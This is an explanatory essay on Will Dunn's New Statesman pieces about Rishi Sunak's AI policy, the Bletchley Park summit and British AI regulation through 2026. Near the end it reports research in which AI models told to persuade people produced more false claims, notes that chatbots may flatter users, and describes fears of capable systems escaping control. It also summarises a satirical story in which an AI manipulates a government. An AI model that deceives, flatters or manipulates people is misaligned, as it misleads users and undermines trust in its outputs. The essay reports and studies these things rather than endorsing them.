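# Will Dunn on Rishi Sunak's AI safety agenda and the Bletchley Park summit

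## What did Sunak's government do about AI in 2023, and what did Dunn write about it?

Will Dunn is the business editor of the New Statesman, a British weekly politics and culture magazine. Between March 2023 and April 2026 he wrote four pieces relevant to how British governments have handled artificial intelligence (AI). The first three came out in 2023, under Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024. That year Sunak declined to pass a new law on AI and invited governments and technology companies to the first international summit on the technology's dangers, held at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking.

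Dunn usually writes about inflation, housing, the Bank of England, work and the cost of living. In early 2024 he was writing about a water company at risk of insolvency, and about why savings from government efficiency would be harder to achieve than either main party supposed. He approaches AI in much the same way, asking who owns it, what the state spends on it and what the country gets in return. He has been less definite about what the technology will do. In *There is no chance the government will regulate AI*, Dunn (2023) allowed that it could prove a huge benefit, a disaster or a damp squib. He is therefore more a critic of industrial policy than of the technology, though one of the four pieces, a book review, discusses how chatbots work.

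### The white paper and the taskforce

The government began on 29 March 2023, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) on regulating AI. Ministers often issue a white paper ahead of a bill, but no bill accompanied this one. It set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions) and left existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and financial services, to apply them in their own fields. Ministers said they expected to place a legal duty on those regulators when parliamentary time allowed. They described the approach as "pro-innovation", while Dunn and others called it light-touch.

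The policy was older than Sunak's premiership. The National AI Strategy of 2021, which Dunn quoted in his column, had promised to "build the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". The department, however, was less than two months old in March. One of Dunn's sources later told him that many of its civil servants had gone for months without an office, an email address or equipment.

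In April the government announced a £100m taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that products such as ChatGPT run on. Ministers at first wanted it to build up British capability as well as make the technology safe. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and it was mostly studying risk.

Catastrophic risk from AI had little place in the white paper, but by the autumn it was at the front of the government's policy. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes how the worry reached Downing Street. Henry de Zoete, an adviser who arrived there in 2022, had worked in Silicon Valley with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He went to see Simon Case, then Britain's most senior civil servant, and told him that executives from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their own models were doing.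 De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing AI-generated imitation of a voice. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

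Dunn gathered this from interviews, most of them anonymous, about three years after the events. If the dates are right, though, Altman met Sunak at about the time the department was finishing its white paper. After the warnings, ministers kept the light-touch policy and added a second policy to it.

### The speech of 26 October

Sunak gave a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, a week before the summit. He began the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) with the dangers. He said AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, help terrorists, and give criminals new means of fraud, cyber-attack and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of it altogether. He quoted a statement by AI experts that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The government published its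 own analysis of the risks that day, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

Sunak then qualified the warning, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction now and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued for acting, because the consequences would be very grave if this unlikely event did happen, and because many of the people building the technology were warning about it themselves.

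Sunak announced a government body, the AI Safety Institute, rather than a new law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, because Britain believed in innovation and would always presume in favour of it, and because it was hard to see how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The government would try to understand AI first. Only developers were then testing their models for safety, and Sunak said the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". The institute would examine and test new types of AI for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and share its work with other countries.

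Sunak tied AI safety to investment. "The future of AI is safe AI," he said, and a country that led in safety would attract the jobs and money that came with the technology. He also praised Britain's tax regime, its visas for entrepreneurs and its record in drawing the European headquarters of AI companies. On this view, a testing institute helps promote Britain because it reassures the public without burdening the firms the country hopes to attract.

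The argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. A government that cannot tell what a model is capable of will probably write a poor law about it, and expertise inside the state is useful even if no law follows. Sunak said that incentives to compete pushed companies to build the best models quickest, so outsiders had to check them. But the checking depended on access that the same companies chose to give, and he proposed no power to hold back a model that failed. He also did not say how much understanding the government would need before regulating.

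Sunak listed £100m for the taskforce, which he described as more than any other country was spending on AI safety. He also listed almost £1bn for a supercomputer, £2.5bn for quantum computers and a further £100m to speed up the use of AI in treating disease. Quantum computing is a separate programme and perhaps should be left out of the comparison, but the supercomputer alone was to cost nearly ten times as much as the taskforce.

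### Bletchley Park, 1 and 2 November

The government limited the summit to "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly describes the scope as the safety of foundation models at the edge of research. The definition has no fixed threshold, so a model that counts as frontier AI one year can stop counting the next. It also leaves out much of the software already used to make decisions about people in 2023, such as systems that sift job applications.

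That choice had already drawn complaints by the day of Sunak's speech, when the Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, reported criticism of a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, confirmed only that day that she would come. As the institute's Matthew Gill noted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Sunak got Harris, the European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk to attend. China also attended. Sunak had defended its invitation in the speech, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

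On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories accept that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, deliberate or accidental. They agree to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, develop domestic policies in proportion to them, and keep meeting. The Declaration has no legal force. It sets no limit on what a company may build and creates no inspector or penalty, and its signatories expressly accept that countries may regulate in different ways. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* accurately complained of a "clear lack of steps for regulating the technology", though Sunak had not promised any. A week earlier he had asked for a first international statement about the nature of the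 risks, which the Declaration provided. He had also proposed that an expert panel, modelled on the one that reports on climate science, publish a report on the state of the research. The countries at Bletchley backed the report and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it.

On the second day, Sunak announced a more practical agreement, under which "like-minded governments", not including China, could assess the models of eight leading technology companies before release, according to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*. The agreement was voluntary, so a company that changed its mind would break no British law. Sunak still approved of the arrangement in November 2025, when he told the columnist Parmy Olson in an interview that companies were "working really well" with the security researchers in London who tested their models, and that the right thing was "not to regulate".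 In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, Olson (2025) took this as a considerable softening of his view. His view of the risks may have softened that much, but his position on regulation had changed less from his earlier "not to rush to regulate".

The AI Safety Institute grew out of the taskforce and was formally established at the summit. Its founding remit was to test advanced models, research safety and share its findings with governments, companies and the public. It was not a regulator. Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Dunn uses the later name when he writes about Sunak's time in office.

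President Biden and the Labour Party took other approaches the same week. On 30 October Biden signed an extensive executive order on AI, and the United States then announced its own safety institute. On 2 November Labour, then in opposition, said companies should have to report to a regulatory body before training any model above a certain level of capability. The New Statesman reported Labour's plan that day alongside a Survation poll for the foundation Luminate, in which 71 per cent of people wanted technology companies to "prioritise quality and safety, even if it takes longer", and 12 per cent preferred rapid innovation with some risk. The poll question was about safety versus speed in general and didn't mention a law, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted Labour's scheme. It does suggest that Sunak would have risked little public opposition by being stricter.

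### Dunn's four pieces

Dunn's writing on the subject falls on either side of these events, and at some distance from them.

- On 29 March 2023, the day of the white paper, he published the column *There is no chance the government will regulate AI*, which forecasts that Britain will play no effective part in governing the technology.
- On 9 September 2023 came Dunn's *The AI that solved climate change* (2023), a satirical short story about a Conservative prime minister who presents an AI model as the answer to global warming.
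- On 4 October 2023 he reviewed *The Coming Wave*, a book by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, and Dunn (2023), in *Trapped in the AI echo chamber*, asked whether the industry's warnings of disaster also served its interests.
- On 9 April 2026 he published *The silent coup*, a long investigation into the spread of AI through the British state, with a short passage that looks back on Sunak, Bletchley and the Institute.

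The magazine promoted the column again in May 2023, after Altman told a US Senate committee that government regulation of AI was "crucial". The text was unchanged since March, before the taskforce existed.

*The prime minister and the AI that solved the climate crisis* (2023) is a story and, unlike Dunn's other pieces, makes no explicit argument, but it shows how he saw the government's fondness for technology companies before the summit. It is set in September 2024, after a summer so hot that the tarmac is melting. According to the magazine's summary of the recorded version, the prime minister is thinking about skiing in Aspen and a well-paid job in Silicon Valley, and wants to unveil something ground-breaking before he leaves. The summary does not name him, but readers in 2023 would have had little trouble recognising Sunak. Dunn reported in 2026 that Sunak had taken advisory roles at Microsoft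 and Anthropic.

Dunn spent about a year interviewing past and present ministers, officials, advisers, technologists and MPs for *The silent coup*, which is mostly about the Labour government. His later article, from mid-2026, covers what its summary line calls a "festival of AI optimism" in London, also well after Sunak's time.

Three of the four pieces came before the summit, and the fourth came more than two years after it. No article by Dunn from the week of the summit has been found, whether on the Royal Society speech, the Declaration or Sunak's public conversation with Musk on the evening of 2 November. The New Statesman did cover all this. Its piece of 2 November first went out in the Morning Call newsletter, and there is no evidence that Dunn wrote it. The magazine's long essay on Sunak's admiration for men like Musk, *How Rishi Sunak became the first Silicon Valley prime minister*,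 is by the historian Quinn Slobodian. When Dunn attacked the government's policy in 2023, he was responding to the white paper, before the Declaration or the Institute existed.

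## Why did Dunn expect Britain not to regulate AI?

In his column of 29 March 2023, Dunn predicted that the government would certainly "play no effective role in regulating" AI. He pointed to what had happened with social media, and argued that Parliament was slow, that people barely understood the models, and that technology companies could take their business to another country.

### The precedent of social media

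Dunn saw no reason why ministers who had not regulated social media would do better with AI. Facebook arrived in Britain in October 2005, and he wrote that the country had since passed no new laws to regulate the use of social media. He counted six brief mentions of social media in all British Acts of Parliament. In those years, he wrote, the platforms had polarised politics, undermined local newspapers and spread anger, misinformation and bullying.

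Dunn's main example is Molly Russell, who died from self-harm in 2017 at age 14. Recommendation algorithms had shown her hundreds of images and videos about depression and self-harm, and in September 2022 a coroner attributed her death at least partly to online content. After the inquest, Matt Hancock told the press he had long been concerned "that we act now". Hancock had been the minister for digital policy and then for health, so Dunn called the remark an admission of failure.

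Dunn's "none" is too strong. The Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it a crime to share private sexual images without consent, though it binds users more than companies. The Data Protection Act 2018 did bind companies, and it led to a code under which platforms should give children high privacy settings by default. From November 2020 Ofcom, the communications regulator, had powers over video-sharing platforms based in Britain, including TikTok. Six days after the column came out, the Information Commissioner fined TikTok £12.7m for misusing children's data. Dunn's precedent still holds in a narrower form, because Britain had no Act that made platforms responsible for the harmful material they carried and recommended, which is the gap that mattered in Molly Russell's case.

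An Act to fill the gap was also closer than Dunn implied. The government published a draft of the Online Safety Bill in May 2021, about three and a half years after her death, though Dunn wrote that it took five years "even to be written". The House of Commons had passed the bill two months before his column, and it became law on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak told the Royal Society that Britain would not rush to regulate AI.

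The Online Safety Act covers search engines and services where users share material with one another. Companies must assess the risk of illegal content, remove such content, and protect children from material that encourages suicide or self-harm. Ofcom can fine a company £18m or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The same rules apply to AI-generated images that users post, but the Act does not govern how a company trains a model or decides to release one.

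Parliament did legislate within seven months of Dunn saying it hadn't, but the process was still very slow. Ofcom could not enforce the duties on illegal content until March 2025, or those on protecting children until July 2025, nearly twenty years after Facebook arrived.

Dunn had also pointed out that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was refusing in advance to comply with important parts of the bill. The best-known dispute was over WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, whose managers said they would rather lose British users than weaken its encryption. Parliament still passed the law with a power to require the scanning of private messages, but the threat won a concession in practice. Ministers said they would use the power only once the technology made scanning feasible, and WhatsApp stayed.

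### Slow laws and opaque models

Dunn was rude about individual politicians, such as the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, who responded to the Cabinet Office's ban on TikTok from government devices by using his own TikTok account to share a film clip of Leonardo DiCaprio shouting that he wasn't leaving. But Dunn thought the deeper trouble was that government and technology companies move at different speeds. Silicon Valley companies try to grow as fast as possible and leave profit, morality and the law for later. As an example of how slowly the state moves, he gave the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main law against hacking, which had "hardly been updated for 30 years". In May 2026, the government was still only saying that it intended to update the Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

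His argument about understanding is weaker. Deep learning systems, which include ChatGPT, had made accurate medical diagnoses and solved mathematical problems in ways researchers couldn't explain. Dunn therefore saw zero chance that politicians "of the calibre of Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries", who had signed the National AI Strategy, could regulate them effectively. Both had left the cabinet by the time he wrote. More importantly, ministers seldom understand in detail what they regulate. They set up agencies that do, and medicines regulators approve drugs based on trial results even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Opacity is a good reason to judge a model by how it behaves in tests. It also makes a badly written law more likely, but it doesn't mean there will be no law.

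### Money and the threat to leave

Dunn's economic argument would hold even if every minister were an expert. He assumed that the government wants AI companies to bring their work to Britain, and that it can attract them with public money or undemanding rules. The United States can afford to spend the money, but Britain can't, so it offers undemanding rules. A strict law would remove that attraction, and Dunn presumed that the companies "would simply go elsewhere". He added that companies can threaten to withhold the benefits of their work from any government that believes it needs them to "keep up with the pace of change", a phrase he took from Dorries.

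To show the difference in resources between America and Britain, Dunn compared the $1.8bn the American government would spend that year on AI outside defence with the Manchester Prize, which Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, had just announced. The prize offered £1m a year for ten years for AI research, and Dunn put it at 0.06 per cent of the American figure. £1m was then worth about $1.23m, so the share was nearer 0.07 per cent. That error is trivial, but comparing one prize with a national research budget is misleading.

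The same Budget included about £900m (roughly $1.1bn) for a supercomputer and other computing for AI research. That is 60 per cent of Dunn's American figure, although the British money was to last several years and other sciences would share the machines. The £100m taskforce, worth about 7 per cent of the American figure, followed a month later, too late for Dunn to have included it. The American economy was also around eight times the size of Britain's, so one would expect Britain to spend less.

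None of this reverses his conclusion, because a fair comparison would still have shown that Britain could not match American spending. The $1.8bn covered only one year and excluded the Pentagon. British promises also proved unreliable. Labour cancelled the planned Edinburgh supercomputer in August 2024, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750m.

Spending may not be the right explanation, however. The European Union could not have lured OpenAI or Google away from California with subsidies either, yet it passed a comprehensive AI Act in 2024. Companies are reluctant to give up its market of about 450 million people. In May 2023, Altman seemed open to regulation when he called for a licensing agency for powerful models in his Senate testimony, which prompted the New Statesman to promote Dunn's column again. Eight days later he said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply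 with the planned Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and the EU went ahead.

Britain has a smaller market and had less to bargain with. In a newsletter that month, the New Statesman (2023) reported that Britain had failed to interest the White House in a trade and technology council like the one the US had with the EU. It warned that Britain could be squeezed between the two. This market-size version of the argument seems to me stronger than Dunn's version about research budgets.

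There is some evidence of how regulation affects access to new products. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith treats this as a warning against more regulation. But Britain had no general AI law to account for its 7 per cent, and the four-point difference is modest given how much more the EU regulates. A British law might still reduce access more than the EU's did, because companies have less to lose by leaving a smaller market.

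### What Parliament had passed by December 2026

By early December 2026 Britain had no general AI law and no law aimed at frontier models, though Parliament had passed narrower measures. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set rules for self-driving cars. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, made it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. It also amended existing privacy law, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* notes. Sunak left office without legislating for the duty on regulators that his white paper had foreseen.

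Labour promised more in its 2024 manifesto, which offered "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the commitment in vaguer terms, but Labour had not delivered it by December 2026. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill to create an AI authority. Fortune reported that he called the supposed choice between innovation and regulation "complete nonsense". His bill lapsed at the 2024 election and he reintroduced it in March 2025, but bills of this kind rarely pass without the government's support.

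In the autumn of 2026, ministers became more interested in legislation. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Later in September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, said the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

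On 12 October the minister, Narayan, went further, saying in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." The legislation was to be the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could cover the risk of losing control of AI systems, and how operators could report near misses.

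A week later the government tabled an amendment, and accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith thought it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and punish those that refused. This broader reading depends on the bill's power to designate "critical suppliers". If an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer might count as one. Even then, the powers would reach developers through the services that use their models, which is less than Labour originally promised.

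The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including no legal power to obtain access to models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt a model's deployment. The MPs recommended targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

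On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. He worried that Britain might legislate and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Dunn had made a very similar economic argument more than three and a half years earlier, when a different party was in government, though he expected ministers to fear losing investment, whereas Reynolds feared losing the products.

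### The case for waiting

The EU's experience partly supports Sunak's argument for understanding AI before legislating. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them before it passed. A British bill drafted that year would probably have lacked the same rules. In February 2024, Sunak's ministers accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once the risks were better understood.

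This is a reasonable answer to Dunn's complaint that ministers did not understand the technology, since it gives them time to learn, but it is a weaker answer on speed. The Online Safety Act took more than four years to become law after its white paper, and longer to enforce, so a government that waits until it understands the problem before drafting rules will not have them for several more years. Ministers could have legislated early for powers to demand information and incident reports, which require less knowledge of the technology and would have helped them learn about it.

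Waiting also doesn't address the threat to leave. By 2026 the state had three years of experience in testing advanced models, but Reynolds's objection was about bargaining power, and more research into how models behave won't make Britain a bigger market. According to Constantin, Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does have that legal power, but the companies might sell elsewhere rather than accept its terms.

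### No new law, or no influence?

Dunn ran two predictions together in the column. He expected no meaningful new law on AI, and he expected the white paper to have "no effect whatsoever" on what overseas companies did to British society. The prediction about law held for frontier models until December 2026. A law may still have been possible. Labour won an election after promising to legislate and then failed to do so, which suggests that different ministers might have acted.

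Dunn's prediction about influence was less accurate, because governments can affect companies without passing a law about AI. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network, after users had its chatbot Grok produce sexualised images of real people. Ofcom acted under the Online Safety Act, whose delay as a bill Dunn had cited as proof that Britain could not regulate technology. X restricted the feature within days. Other governments were also pressing the company, so Ofcom was not solely responsible, but it helped change an AI product made abroad.

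Britain also had some influence through the AI Safety Institute's voluntary arrangement with leading companies. The Institute for Government had warned in 2023 that light regulation at home could leave Britain with little say if the United States and the EU agreed on stricter rules. They did not, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. By late 2026, Constantin reports, officials feared that the AI Safety Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator, and protecting this informal influence had become one of the government's reasons for not seeking legal powers.

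## Did Dunn believe the warnings that AI could destroy humanity?

Dunn mostly did not believe the warnings. In October 2023 he told politicians to listen to people who warned of catastrophe, and he accepted that AI could soon do serious damage. But he doubted that the machines were what their makers claimed, and he suspected that the warnings were good for business. He made this case in his review of *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind and then, in 2022, a second AI company, Inflection. Three weeks after the Bletchley summit, he was blunter in *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests* (Dunn, 2023), where he called self-aware super-intelligence "science fiction". He did worry about AI's power to persuade.

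### Echoes without understanding

The review opens with Julia Donaldson's children's book *The Highway Rat*, in which a duck lures a greedy rat into a cave. The rat shouts his demands for sweets, mistakes the echo for another voice, and follows it in. Dunn argued that large language models are that kind of echo. A model breaks text into fragments called tokens, learns from trillions of sentences how they relate, and works out which sequence people are most likely to accept as a good answer. It learns that "pencil" often appears near "paper", but it has no contact with actual pencils. Philosophers of language since Gottlob Frege have looked for meaning in the link between a word and the thing it denotes, and on Dunn's account ChatGPT lacks that link because it has only the words.

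Dunn concluded that a chatbot's claim to have feelings is worthless as evidence, since the same chatbot will deny having them if prompted. That is still a good argument. His argument that developers had not programmed any capacity for understanding into the software was weaker. Developers train a model and find out afterwards what it can do, and they didn't program ChatGPT to translate Welsh, for example. Dunn had complained in March that researchers couldn't explain how such systems reached their answers. He also thought chatbots had passed Alan Turing's "imitation game", because they could persuade people they were sentient. Turing set a harder test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and has to tell which is which.

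In June 2026, AIhub (2026), a news site about AI research, reported that an OpenAI model had solved an 80-year-old problem by finding a counterexample to a famous conjecture. The model can't have copied the answer from its training text, because no one had found it before, so Dunn was wrong to suggest that such systems merely give back what people put in. Mathematicians can also check a counterexample for themselves, so it doesn't matter how convincing the model sounds. Dunn's doubt about understanding remains, since correct mathematics doesn't settle whether a system grasps what its words refer to, or experiences anything. But the warnings of catastrophe were about what AI could do, and a model that understood nothing could still help someone make a virus.

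### People as machines

Suleyman wrote that AI can "ace" the exams that lawyers and doctors take. Dunn replied that a string of acceptable tokens may be almost enough to pass an exam, but that being a doctor takes a human mind that evolved to cope with real life. He objected more strongly to the idea, which he thought popular among AI developers, that people also just receive inputs and generate outputs. He said Altman held this view and called it "a dehumanising view, corrosive to conventional ethics". Altman had tweeted in December 2022 that he was a "stochastic parrot" and so was everyone else. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues had coined the phrase for software that strings words together by probability.

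An unpleasant view can still be true, and plenty of people who think the mind is a physical process treat others decently. The extinction warnings don't depend on that view either. Dunn's complaint works better as advice about which jobs to hand over to AI. In 2026 he reported that text from a language model had ended up in an act of Parliament, and Bender told him, "Writing is thinking. Reading is thinking." If officials and ministers work out what they mean while drafting a law, a good deal is lost when software drafts it for them, however good the text. This argument applies just as well to models far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023.

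### Who gains from a warning?

In late September 2023 Lilian Weng, a safety executive at OpenAI, tweeted that a spoken conversation with ChatGPT about stress had made her feel "heard & warm". OpenAI had announced the voice feature the day before. Dunn asked whether people like Weng were rats, who believe the echo, or ducks, who know what it is and use it.

Dunn wrote that the fear behind the warnings of disaster might be genuine, but that it was "also financially useful", because investors like power even when it is destructive. He added that AI companies could "set the terms for their own regulation" by describing a crisis that only they could solve.

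Dunn's financial evidence was that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, gained $34bn in value on the day in May 2023 when Altman told a Senate committee that AI could do significant harm to the world. That was about 1.5 per cent of the company's value, and Microsoft's shares often moved that much in a day. The European Commission had also approved Microsoft's takeover of the games company Activision Blizzard the day before. Showing that the warning raised the price would require at least comparing Microsoft with other technology shares that day and checking when the rise happened. Even then, investors might have liked the senators' friendliness rather than the talk of harm. Altman told the same hearing that he held no shares in OpenAI.

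The claim about regulation has better support. Altman proposed licensing, which an established company could cope with more easily than a new one. His brief threat to leave Europe suggests he liked the EU's rules much less. In November Dunn named OpenAI among the companies whose lobbying was weakening the EU's AI Act.

But much of the industry disliked talk of extinction, which makes it less likely that such talk was a marketing strategy. Dunn reported in 2026 that a former official remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, protesting about the focus on safety: "You're putting people off AI." Less than two weeks after the review, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in which he treated slowing AI down as a form of murder. Both men had commercial reasons to want less alarm. Altman also expressed his fears months before OpenAI existed, when he blogged in early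 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Some of those giving the warnings had less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. Yoshua Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Both signed the statement on extinction that Sunak later quoted. Their signatures don't show that the danger is real, since scientists have reputations to protect and disinterested people can be wrong, but they make it hard to explain the whole alarm as salesmanship. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with them, thought the fear of extinction was misplaced, but he worked for Meta, so anyone who discounts Altman's view because of his employer's interests should discount LeCun's too.

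A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Dunn did not quite deny this. He advised politicians to listen to people like Suleyman but ask whether their warnings "could serve more than one purpose". That is sensible when a company proposes how it should be regulated, but it doesn't help a minister judge how likely the catastrophe is.

### Suleyman's case for containment

Suleyman worried about synthetic biology as well as AI. In Dunn's summary of the argument, the most powerful weapons used to be nuclear bombs, which only rich states could afford, but machine intelligence and gene editing may soon give comparable power to a terrorist group or a cult. Shortly before Covid-19, Suleyman attended a seminar where someone suggested that a hobbyist with a $25,000 DNA synthesiser could start a pandemic. Dunn added that gene sequencing had become a million times cheaper in 20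 years. But sequencing means reading DNA. An attacker would need to make it, and the cost of doing that has fallen much more slowly.

Suleyman thought that nobody could prevent or ignore these technologies, but that companies and governments could contain them. He meant that they could keep the ability to limit the technologies and, if necessary, shut them down. His book proposes much more safety research, outside audits, international treaties, and the use of choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to gain time. Several of these measures would have made business harder for his own company. He offered aviation as proof that a culture of safety can work, since people travel at 500 miles an hour, seven miles up, more safely than they walk beside a road.

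The example is encouraging, but aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and governments could then ground the planes. Nobody would want to learn about engineered pandemics by waiting for them to happen. And if aviation is evidence that containment works, it is evidence for containment backed by laws and inspectors, which is closer to what Dunn wanted than to voluntary cooperation.

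Dunn agreed with Suleyman more than the tone of the review suggests. He found Suleyman's choice of risks "convincing". He accepted that deepfakes might disrupt elections and that AI might help someone cause havoc with a digital or biological virus. A bad enough biological virus would be a catastrophe. Dunn's doubts were mostly about machines with minds of their own.

### Priests and believers

A month before the review, Dunn had made fun of faith in AI in his short story "The AI that solved climate change". Its prime minister spends his evenings with a company called Axon, whose staff are proud that they no longer understand their own model, Tom. The narrator, a consultant, finds this "a bit Catholic" because the basic idea is absurd, but so much money has gone into it that arguing seems rude. In front of an audience in Westminster Hall, the prime minister opens a box that should hold Tom's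 answer to global warming and finds a couple of thousand sheets of policy. They require Britain to ban meat, golf and sports utility vehicles, and to end capitalism. He tears at the wiring, but Tom, although unplugged, explains that the first part of the plan was to show the public that a government with the answers would still do nothing, while a crowd gathers outside. The story satirises politicians who want a machine to spare them from politics, and one shouldn't take it as Dunn's view of what AI could do, or of climate policy.

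Dunn made another religious comparison in his November article, this time about real people. Four independent board members who held no shares controlled OpenAI through a charity. On 17 November they sacked Altman, while the company was approaching a valuation of $86bn. Microsoft, which had reportedly committed $13bn, offered to hire him, and more than 700 employees threatened to follow. By 22 November he was back at OpenAI with a new board. Dunn compared the old board to priests who had forgotten that their job was to anoint power, not direct it, and concluded that "AI companies will never regulate themselves".

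This partly answers the question about rats and ducks, because people with no financial stake had acted against the company's financial interest. It's less clear that they acted out of fear of AI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur who knew some of them, told Dunn that the cause may have been Altman's urge to expand. But Dunn no longer thought sincerity mattered much, because the investors would win even if some of the people in charge meant what they said about safety.

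In the article, Dunn also made the biggest mistake in his scepticism, which was to confuse capability with sentience. OpenAI's board was supposed to decide when the company had built artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Dunn quoted this definition, but then explained it as deciding when the machine was sentient, or alive. People who fear losing control of AI are mostly afraid of very capable systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and a system could do that without being aware of anything. Most of the warnings therefore did not depend on the "self-aware super-intelligence" that Dunn dismissed.

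By 2026 Dunn had set aside the question of sentience, saying his special report wasn't about it. He still described belief in superintelligence in religious terms, but he now wrote that many influential people "really believe this is going to happen".

### The persuasion machine

From the start, Dunn's own main fear was AI's power to persuade. His March 2023 column opened by describing how the internet sorted people into broad groups and showed everyone in a group the same things. A language model, he wrote, could rewrite an article each time someone opened it, using the kind of sentence that reader found most persuasive, and could redesign every advert to play on the reader's hunger, greed or fear. In 2026 Dunn called the chatbot "a persuasion machine". He reported that soon after ChatGPT appeared, Hinton had warned a Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, about what a superintelligence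 might get people to do, given that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol just by tweeting.

He cited research done largely by staff of the institute Sunak had set up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 76,977 British participants, some of whom may have taken part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. Compared with a control group, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's position in the average version of the experiment and 15.9 in the most persuasive versions. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A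 month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

This supports the fear in Dunn's 2026 article better than the one in his column. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the individual. All three used people's stated reasons, and two also used details such as age and party. Tailoring added less than half a point on average, and no method added more than one. Models did best when they supplied a lot of facts, or claims that looked like facts.

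About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false ones. Dunn suggested that either models learn that untrue claims are more persuasive, or they run out of accurate material and start "bullshitting". Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

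Dunn also treated persuasion as part of chatbots' basic design, because developers build them to give answers that users will accept. But the models in these experiments were told to change people's minds. A chatbot built to give acceptable answers may be more likely to flatter users than to change their views, because agreeing with them is the easiest way to give an answer they will accept.

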